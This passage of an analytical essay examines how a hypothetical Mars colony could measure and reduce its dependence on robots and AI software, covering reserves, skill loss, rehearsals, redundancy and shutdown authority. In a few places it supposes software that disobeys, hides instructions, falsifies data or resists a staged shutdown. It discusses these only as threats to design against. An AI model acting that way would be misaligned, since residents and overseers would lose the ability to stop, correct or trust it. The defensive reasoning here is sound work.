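The European Commission regulation also puts a grid on alert if its reserve capacity is down by more than 20% for over half an hour and the operator can't make up the difference. A colony could use a similar rule for its stores. In the earlier case of the undersized water plant, the reserve would have fallen by 25% after three and a half months, warning residents more than five months before it fell to 20 days.

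Planning for single losses isn't always enough. Spain and Portugal were under the same regulation in April 2025, but their grids still collapsed when several problems combined.

### Measuring dependence on AI

Researchers are also trying to measure how much people depend on AI, often with questionnaires. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-assessment tool, lists several questionnaires, including the 22-item AI Dependence Scale. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, recommends keeping trust, reliance and dependency separate, because a high trust score doesn't show whether somebody has good judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds little agreement on how to measure whether people rely on AI to the right degree.

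*Who's in Charge?* (2026) grades dependence in real conversations with the chatbot Claude. At the lowest level, people manage normally without AI. At a moderate level, they find it hard to function and become distressed when it is unavailable. A colony needs to know something similar, but the conversations all took place while the AI was working, so they don't directly show how people cope without it.

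Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure what people do instead of what they write about themselves. Their score is

(m − n) / m

where n is the number of steps somebody takes with AI and m is an estimate of how many an average person would need without it. A job that takes 12 steps instead of 20 scores 0.4. In a test, 40 developers built web applications in either one hour or four. Earlier research suggested that those with less time would rely more on AI, and their average score was indeed higher, at 0.45 compared with 0.31. The amount of AI-written code they kept and their own ratings of mental effort didn't show a statistically significant difference.

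For a colony, the offloading score has the same flaw as the robots' share of work, because it measures how much work the person was saved and not whether they could have done it without help. Some developers scored fairly high and still understood their code well, apparently because they had used the AI to learn.

A more direct method is to take the AI away. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to do without chatbots for four working days. They often underestimated how long their work would take, and they put off some tasks or accepted lower quality. One student said that she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. The study was tiny and didn't time the work, but its participants were overoptimistic in the same way as Ford's suppliers.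 Colonists could well underestimate restoration times for the same reason.

People who depend heavily on AI may also refuse to be tested without it. In a trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) paid 57 developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR concluded that its results were unreliable, partly because they left out the work in which AI probably helped most. If a colony let its departments choose what to test, it might never test the services that people could no longer run.

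Accidental outages avoid this problem because nobody volunteers for them. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 failures of AI services and compared them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage, about two-thirds as many traders as usual released new programs, but programs already in use kept trading as before. Many of the delayed releases seem to have followed within days. A colony's plant might likewise keep running for a while after the decision software failed, so a few hours without trouble wouldn't prove that residents could do without the software.

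Some people keep part of what they learned from AI. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. When it was down, they still worked faster than they had before using it. A colony could gather similar evidence by recording what residents manage to do each time its robots break down.

### The example colony's scorecard

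The example colony's scores are:

| Indicator (illustration) | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air reserve | 10 / 3 | 3.3 | Passes |
| Water reserve | 60 / 20 | 3.0 | Passes |
| Food reserve | 120 / 150 | 0.8 | Fails |
| Manual capacity now | 360,000 / 300,000 | 1.2 | Passes |
| Manual capacity after two years without practice | 291,600 / 300,000 | 0.97 | Fails |
| Supervision share | 18,250 / 240,000 | 7.6% | No fixed limit |
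| Concentration of command | 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² | 0.66 | No fixed limit |

The lowest of these ratios determines whether the residents could survive a shutdown, so averaging them would be a mistake. The three reserves average 2.4, which seems comfortable, but the residents would still run out of food before the harvest.

Small differences mean little when the inputs are so uncertain. The manual ratio of 0.97 might be 1.05, so the colony should treat it as a warning that it has no margin left. The score of 1.2 is hardly safer. The crew of Biosphere 2 needed almost twice the hours its planners expected, and the same proportional error in the colony's estimate of survival work would reduce 1.2 to 0.65.

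### Why the colony has to rehearse

Residents can only guess at restoration time and manual capacity until they stop the machines and do the work themselves. In a rehearsal, they might find that the valve handles are missing, or that the gas alarms run on the same computer as the robots. They would also learn how long the work takes when they have to look things up.

Shelby divides a company's dependencies on AI into three classes. A system is *substitutable* if the company can switch to another, *degradable* if it can fall back on something slower, such as manual work, within an acceptable time, and *irreducible* otherwise. He argues that a manual fallback is "fictional" unless the company has the staff for it and they are still competent and practise often enough. The example colony's dependence on its greenhouse robots is irreducible under Shelby's definition because a harvest grown by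 people would come too late, though the colony might list the robots as degradable because people can grow food too.

The residents would have to check the quality of a service as well as whether it was running. Shelby warns that AI systems can keep producing results on time while the results get steadily worse, and the same could happen at a water plant run by hand. If the pumps ran throughout the rehearsal but the water slowly became unsafe, the residents would have failed.

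Stopping every greenhouse robot to test food production would be dangerous, but people could take over a tenth of the greenhouse for the full 150 days from conversion to first harvest. That would test the restoration time and give a rough estimate of the hours of work the rest would need. It wouldn't show whether the colony had enough skilled growers to convert the whole greenhouse at once.

Outside help can make a colony look more independent in a rehearsal than it is. Turyshev argues that a test of independence must count expert advice from Earth, software checks, calibration equipment and hidden stores as support if the colony couldn't manage without them. He adds that surviving for a time without deliveries proves only that the colony can last that long, unless it also replaces its equipment and refills its reserves.

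The colony could record how fast people improve during a rehearsal, because the model by Park and colleagues predicts that people who still have some skill will relearn quickly, while those who have lost nearly all of it will hardly improve for a very long time. Nobody has confirmed this in a workplace, but if a crew's output hadn't risen after ten days, that would be a bad sign whatever the explanation.

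Even a perfect record of rehearsals can't rule out rare failures. If a colony carried out ten similar, independent rehearsals without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that restoration fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 rehearsals without a failure, at the same confidence level. Rehearsals are therefore much more useful for finding mistakes in the scorecard than for proving the colony safe.

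### How a colony could game its score

An operator whose contract depended on the scorecard would have a reason to make it look good, and so would a council before an election. They could do this without moving a single robot or adding a day of food:

| Change on paper (illustration) | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the food reserve at 80% rations | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Cut the definition of survival work to 250,000 hours, after two years without practice | 0.97 | 1.17 |
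| Divide the company's 80 robots equally among four subsidiaries | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The first two changes could be made honestly. People can live on 80% rations for a while, and a colony may find it can do without some of the work on its survival list. But anyone who changes a definition should also recalculate the earlier scores, or the improvement in the score will look like real progress. The third change is harder to defend, because all four subsidiaries would still take orders from the same company. To detect it, the colony would have to trace who could ultimately give each robot orders.

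A colony could also cheat in a rehearsal. If the managers knew the date, they could fill the stores, have the robots replace every worn part the day before and choose the most experienced crew. They could keep 20 people in practice and let the other 100 lose their skills, although the manual ratio is calculated as if all 120 could work. Drawing the service, the date and the crew by lot would remove most of these advantages. The colony would still have to postpone a rehearsal if a dust storm had cut its power or half the chosen crew were ill, and someone could abuse that exception.

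## How could the dependence be reduced, and at what cost?

Food is the example colony's most urgent problem, because its stored food lasts 120 days and growing a harvest by hand takes 150. The colony could fix that fairly cheaply by storing more. Other ways to reduce its dependence on robots cost more, and their value depends on whether the colony most fears an accident that stops the robots, a person who uses them to rule, or software that stops obeying anyone.

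### Bigger stores and regular practice

Raising the food reserve from 120 to 180 days would raise food's reserve ratio from 0.8 to 1.2. For 200 people at Turyshev's ration of 0.62 kg a day, the extra 60 days would take about 7.4 tonnes of dry food. That is a little over a third of the cargo of a 20-tonne lander, the size considered in studies of crewed Mars missions. The colony could instead save the food from its own harvests, which would take 1,200 days if it grew 5% more than it ate.

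A larger store of food helps against all three dangers, because the residents need to eat no matter why the robots have stopped. But it gives power to whoever controls the warehouse. The extra food comes to about 37 kilograms per person, so the residents could keep it at home, where nobody could easily seize it. The council would then have to check occasionally that they hadn't eaten it.

If each worker spent 100 hours a year practising essential work by hand, the total would be 12,000 hours, or 5% of all human working time, equal to six full-time workers. The practice would partly make up for this lost time, because people who harvest real lettuce free a robot for other work. If practice fully prevented skill loss, the manual ratio would stay at 1.2 instead of falling to 0.97 after two years.

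Nobody knows whether 100 hours would be enough. Most of them should probably go to finding faults and planning repairs, because pilots who rarely flew by hand lost their mental skills sooner than their manual ones. Practice also helps against all three dangers, though a simulator supplied by the operator would cover only the faults the operator chose to include.

### Equipment that people can stop, run and repair

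Repair practice helps only if people can reach the machine. Turyshev wants replaceable units within easy reach, fasteners that stay attached when loosened, and valves that isolate a section before anyone opens it. Every extra connector adds mass and can fail, so it is worth adding only if it makes repairs enough easier. Aisles also take up space, and in the earlier greenhouse illustration, keeping all of them meant forgoing a quarter more growing area.

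Local repair can save a lot of imported mass. Turyshev considers 100 half-tonne units, of which eight need attention each year. Replacing all eight takes 4 tonnes of imports a year. If the colony can fix four out of five by swapping a 100-kilogram part, imports fall to 1.74 tonnes, including supplies for the repair equipment. That equipment weighs 10 tonnes and takes 4.4 years to save its own mass in imports. With fewer than about 51 compatible units, it would take more than ten years, which is a problem for a colony of 200 that may own only a few of each machine.

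Local repair can be worthwhile even when imports are cheaper, because it still works when a ship doesn't come. It also weakens a supplier on Earth who threatens to withhold parts. It does little against faulty or disobedient software if robots do all the repairs. The workshop may also depend on one controller that nobody in the colony can make.

The colony could also build its plant in sections, so that people can stop part of it at a time. Suppose the example colony converts its greenhouse to hand work one quarter at a time, taking 150 days for each. The conversion takes 600 days, and the three quarters still running at any time produce 450 days of food over that period. With the original 120-day store, everyone could eat 95% of a normal ration throughout, compared with 80% if the colony converted everything at once. The residents could also stop after the first quarter if it went badly.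 Converting in stages only works if they still trust the robots in the other sections.

Dividing a structure into sections adds joints, though. In one of Turyshev's examples, a structure has 4,000 joints, and inspectors miss a critical defect in one joint out of every 10,000. The chance that the whole structure is free of such defects is only 67%. Designers therefore have to make sure that a bad joint disables only its own section.

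### Waiting before growing

A colony could grow only if it would still pass the stock and hours tests at its new size. Turyshev proposes a similar rule, that before a settlement takes in more people, it should test what happens if a delivery fails to arrive. With 180 days of food for 200 people, the example colony could grow to 240 before the store fell to 150 days. At 5% growth a year, it would reach that size in less than four years.

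On the hours test, trained adults make the colony safer because each can do twice the survival work that one more resident requires. Children make it less safe for about 20 years. Because a council can hardly forbid births, its main tool would be to limit immigration. A family bound for Mars that missed one launch opportunity would wait 26 months for the next.

Such a limit mainly protects against accidents and lock-in. It also gives somebody the power to choose who may come. An operator paid for each new settler would press the council to relax the limit.

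### Why more of the same robots help little

Spare robots are good protection against ordinary breakdowns. Turyshev considers two robots that can replace each other, each of which fails once every five years on average. If λ is the failure rate and τ the repair time, both are out of action together at a rate of about

2λ²τ

Cutting repair time from 48 hours to six makes this eight times rarer, from about once in 2,300 years to about once in 18,000 years.

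He then adds a common-cause failure, such as a software defect, that disables both robots once in 1,000 years on average. The colony now loses both robots about once in 700 years with slow repairs and once in 950 with fast ones, so faster repairs make the interval 1.36 times as long, instead of eight times.

Adding more robots of the same kind doesn't solve this. Extending his calculation to a third robot shows that, with 48-hour repairs, independent failures would leave all three down together only about once in 1.4 million years. But the shared defect would still stop them all once in 1,000 years, and it would do the same to a fleet of 100. Two robots of different designs that shared only a tenth of those defects would both be down about once in 1,900 years, even with slow repairs.

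### The CrowdStrike outage

A common-cause failure of this kind happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update made the software read a 21st input when it had only 20, without checking that the 21st existed. Computers that received the update crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was still widespread because large organisations relied on CrowdStrike for important services.

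CrowdStrike's automatic checker should have rejected the file, but it had a bug. Staff also trusted the update because earlier ones of the same type had worked. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that the fix was simple, but technicians had to apply it to each computer by hand unless they could automate it. Many systems were back within hours. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the update.

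The example colony's air reserve also lasts ten days. But a colony would have far fewer machines to fix. If each robot took an hour, nine supervisors who knew the fix could restart all 100 in about 11 hours. CrowdStrike told its customers the fix, but a colony whose radio or computers had failed might have to work it out alone.

The colony could avoid most such accidents by updating five robots first and waiting two weeks before updating the others. This takes almost no labour, though the other robots keep any known fault for two weeks longer. Waiting wouldn't help against a defect that appears only on a certain date or in a rare emergency, or against an operator who had hidden an instruction in the software that takes effect later.

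### What two kinds of robot would cost

Using two kinds of robot would protect the example colony much better. Suppose half of its robots ran different software and could do any of the essential jobs. If one kind failed, the other 50 robots would still do 240,000 hours of work a year. People would have to do only 60,000 of the 300,000 hours of survival work, half the time they already spend on essential work.

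One drawback of using two kinds of robot is that the colony would need more spare parts. In the earlier example of 20 identical units and five years without deliveries, it needed eight spares to be 99% sure of having enough. With ten units of each kind, it would need five spares per kind, or ten in all, to be 99% sure of having enough for each kind taken separately, and 11 to be 99% sure of having enough for both.

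Mechanics would also have to learn both systems. If 20 mechanics each spent 50 extra hours a year on the second kind of robot, that would take 1,000 hours a year, much less than the general practice programme. The colony would lose some of the benefit of shared tools and experience. These drawbacks seem moderate relative to the benefit, but only if the two kinds really are different. Two manufacturers may use the same computer chip or the same free software, and both kinds of robot may depend on a single charging station.

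Running the colony's robots on two different software systems protects against accidents and, to some extent, against disobedient machines, because one system can keep working while people stop the other. It does not limit the power of a company that operates both.

### Designing a habitat for freedom

Charles Cockell, whose account of tyranny in space centres on control of oxygen, proposes "freedom engineering". In Space Settlement Progress' interview *Freedom Engineering in Space*, he says engineers should choose designs that are hard to use for coercion. This often requires the same duplication as safety, but freedom and safety sometimes conflict. For example, cameras and microphones throughout a habitat would help engineers find structural damage, but would also help a ruler watch everyone.

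Cockell's main proposal is to have many producers of oxygen. *Freedom Engineering*, Ground Based Space Matters' summary of one of his talks, describes giving every Martian habitat its own version of MOXIE, a NASA device that made oxygen from the carbon dioxide in the planet's atmosphere. MOXIE made at most about 12 grams an hour, and a person needs about 35, so each resident would need three of them or a larger model. The device also wouldn't work on the Moon, which has no such atmosphere. Cockell recognises that somebody could still control the supply of a material the machines need. A household with its own oxygen machine would also depend on whoever runs the power station for its electricity.

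Small producers would also take more work. Salotti's rough estimates imply that managing the air for 200 people would take about 1,000 hours per Earth year with one shared plant. Four plants serving 50 people each would take about 2,600 hours, and 50 plants serving four people each about 15,000, more than the whole practice programme. His sharing factor for oxygen is a guess, and sealed household units might need less attention than he assumes. But on these figures, a few separately run plants would provide most of the protection for a small part of the extra work that 50 plants would require.

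Another proposal, from *Extraterrestrial Liberty* (Cockell, 2015), is to keep plenty of reliable spacesuits that are easy to put on, so that nobody can confine people by withholding a suit. With today's designs, these would be heavy. NASA's space station suit weighs up to about 145 kilograms, so an extra one for every resident would add up to about 29 tonnes, nearly four times as much as the extra food. Simple emergency suits would be lighter and would let people reach another habitat, but people would still have nowhere else to live if the same ruler controlled every habitat.

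Making information public would be much cheaper. Cockell proposes publishing data on oxygen supply and demand, and letting residents chosen by lot attend meetings about air and water and write public reports. He also suggests limited terms for safety officials. These measures would make it harder for a ruler to invent a shortage, and could also expose honest mistakes. They would protect less against deceptive software if that software also produced the data, so residents would need some gauges it couldn't alter.

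Cockell aims these proposals mainly at human rulers. He concedes that a determined despot with enough support could still take over, and says that liberty is "never cheap in resources and human effort". The proposals come from political reasoning, and no settlement has tried them.

### Ownership and the right to repair

Divided ownership would limit an operator's power if residents could live without any one owner's robots. If the example colony's council owned 50 robots capable of any essential job and a company owned the other 50, the company could no longer threaten anyone's survival by withdrawing its fleet. It could still threaten their comfort, because people would have to work 360,000 hours a year, three times as much as before, to keep essential work at its normal level. Dividing the fleet by service would be a mistake, since each owner would have a monopoly on its service.

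Cockell (2009), in *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State*, likewise calls for many competing institutions, above all in oxygen production. But 200 customers may not be enough to support two suppliers. Competition is hard to maintain even in the much larger market for rocket launches. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, calculate that SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit rose from less than 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025, although NASA had tried to keep competitors in business. Frequent launches lower the company's costs, which helps it launch more.

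Residents would therefore need some protection even if they had only one supplier. A right to repair could require the operator to give them manuals, tools, spare parts and passwords, and let them install older software they knew to be safe. The colony would have to keep all this on site, because a manual stored on the operator's server would be useless in a dispute. A right to inspect would let residents, or experts they chose, examine the software and the controls.

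The operator would probably charge more if it had to give up its secrets and its control over repairs. Untrained residents might damage the robots, and a person with the passwords could reprogram them to obey him. Repair rights help after accidents and when the operator withholds service. Inspection might reveal machines that don't follow orders, but experts can't yet be sure of finding every hidden instruction in complex software.

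### Can Earth protect the residents?

A government on Earth could enforce these rights against a company based there. Crawford would go further and make each colony part of a federation from the start. As a first step, he suggests giving responsibility for space to the United Nations Trusteeship Council, which no longer has any territories to supervise. A world space agency could follow. He expects such institutions to take much of this century to develop, so a colony might be founded before one exists to guarantee its rights.

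The guarantor may also depend on the company it is supposed to control. Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX with the East India companies, to which European governments gave trading monopolies and, in some cases, the power to govern and wage war. They argue that governments competing with rivals are reluctant to restrain their own strongest company, and that reform usually follows a crisis. England's East India Company, chartered in 1600, kept its monopoly on British trade with India until 1813. Marcuzzi and Terzi therefore recommend making rules early and supporting more than one provider. The comparison has limits, since SpaceX has no army and governs no territory, but the advice doesn't depend on those powers.

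In an emergency, a neighbouring settlement could help much sooner than Earth. In *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026) argue that even rival settlements should share a "Survival Layer" of technical standards, including distress signals and compatible life-support connectors. Governments on Earth could require companies to meet these standards before licensing their missions. The model is the International Telecommunication Union, which European states founded in 1865 to make their telegraph networks work together and which is based in neutral Switzerland.

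Common standards take little extra work if designers adopt them before building anything, but they can spread a defect between settlements. Settlements should therefore share the shape of an air connector but not the software behind it. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra admit that settlements may stop cooperating once they no longer need one another.

An outside guarantor would help mainly against human rulers, and neighbours with matching connectors would help mainly with accidents. Neither could easily stop software that did not follow commands, though a neighbour could shelter people while they tried to stop it.

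### Limits on what the machines decide

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with the gradual loss of human influence. They propose measuring it, limiting AI, strengthening human influence, and researching how to keep whole societies serving human interests when people and AI systems run them together. The limits could include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and a ban on AI systems owning property. Taxes on what AI systems earn could pay for people to keep taking part in important work.

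In the example colony, the council could require people to decide rationing rules and the order of major repairs. A tax on robot output could pay for the 12,000 hours of practice. Kulveit and colleagues would also require AI systems to produce work that people can understand, which might mean accepting a less efficient repair plan. They suggest using AI delegates to argue for people's interests, but a delegate running the same software as the planner could make the same mistakes.

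These proposals address delegation to machines, and some would also restrain a ruler who used the machines to govern. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that limits on AI sacrifice some of its benefits, and that the more they sacrifice, the more reason people have to evade them. Residents who had to review hundreds of robot jobs a day, for example, would soon be tempted to approve them unread. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits as stopgaps and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the wider process. A colony of 200 has an easier task than a civilisation, because its residents can at least count their robots and practise living without them for a day.

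### Who should hold the switch?

Someone must have the authority to order a shutdown of the robots. If every resident had it, one desperate or angry person might kill the whole colony. A commander who alone had it could rule by threatening to stop the robots, or by refusing to stop them when they harmed other people.

Shared authorisation requires several people to agree. To compare some versions, suppose that each keyholder has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of trying to use the switch wrongly. Suppose also that when the colony really needs a shutdown, each has a 1 in 5 chance of being absent, afraid or bribed. If their choices are independent, the results are:

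| Who must agree (illustration) | Wrongful shutdown in a given year | A necessary shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 200 residents | 18% | Almost never |
| One commander | 0.1% | 20% |
| Any three of nine keyholders | 1 in 12 million | 0.03% |
| All nine keyholders | Almost never | 87% |

The figure of 1 in 12 million for a rule requiring three out of nine keyholders is as unrealistic as the one for independent robots. If a false alarm convinced all the keyholders once a century, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 1% a year. Three friends among them could also extort the colony by threatening a shutdown. The colony could choose keyholders by lot for a year at a time, as Cockell suggests for oxygen meetings, and give them gauges that don't rely on the decision software.

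Finding three keyholders also takes too long if a robot is about to crush somebody. Staged shutdown deals with this by requiring more people to agree as the possible harm increases:

| What stops (illustration) | Who can order it | Harm from a wrongful order |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, or all the robots in one room | Any resident | Some lost work |
| Decision software | Two workers from different teams | A day or two of planning by hand |
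| All robots serving one service | Three of nine keyholders | Some of that service's reserve |
| All robots and the decision software | Five of nine keyholders | Hardship, and deaths if nobody can reverse it |

The last row matters most. A wrongful order to stop the robots need not kill anyone if other people can restart them the same day and the air plant's simple controllers keep running in the meantime. The order becomes deadly if it cuts power to those controllers, or if one person holds the only key for restarting the robots. The colony should therefore protect the authority to restart as carefully as the authority to stop, and ensure that no single switch can cut off the air.

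Staged shutdown protects better against accidents and lone saboteurs, while shared authorisation protects better against a would-be ruler. Stages are a disadvantage against software with aims of its own, because the first stage warns it and gives it time to resist. The keyholders should therefore be able to skip to the last stage, using hand-operated breakers that no software can hold closed.

Neither arrangement helps if everyone would starve after a shutdown. With enough food and practice, the residents could survive one, whether they used the switch themselves or somebody else misused it.

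### The case against too much precaution

Every precaution uses labour or mass that could save lives in some other way. Practice takes as many hours as six full-time jobs, and those hours could go to staffing a clinic or inspecting pressure seals. Suppose this would save one life every four years, or 0.25 a year. Practice would save more lives only if the yearly chance of a long shutdown, multiplied by the lives practice would save in it, exceeded 0.25. Such a shutdown would have to happen more often than once in 800 years if practice would save all 200 residents, or once in 80 years if it would save 20.

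Nobody knows how often a colony would lose its robots for long enough to need manual skills. Faulty software updates are fairly common, but most of the outages they cause, like CrowdStrike's, end long before anyone would need to plant a crop by hand. A colony that distrusted its operator or its software would have more reason to practise manual work than one that feared only accidents.

Running things by hand can also be more dangerous than leaving them to machines. Students in the simulated life-support experiment made fewer mistakes overall with an automatic assistant than without one. New arrivals may not be fit for the work. Turyshev cites a study of 15 astronauts who returned from about six months on the space station with worse mobility, balance and two-handed coordination. Their mobility took around 30 days to approach its earlier level. He concludes that robots and automatic controls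 must do the vital work after arrival until crew members have shown they can do it.

This is a good argument against running the air plant by hand every day, but a weaker one against learning how. People could practise on one unit while the others ran normally, with automatic protection on standby. The colony also shouldn't count newcomers as manual operators during their first weeks.

Heavy precautions could also increase the control they are meant to prevent, because somebody has to inspect the household food, assign the practice and watch the keyholders. A colony with little to spare should begin with measures that need few people to enforce them. Valve handles, hand-operated breakers and a delay before most robots receive an update take few resources, and 7.4 tonnes of food is manageable. Household oxygen plants and a spare suit for everyone could reasonably wait, unless residents already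 feared whoever ran the air plant.
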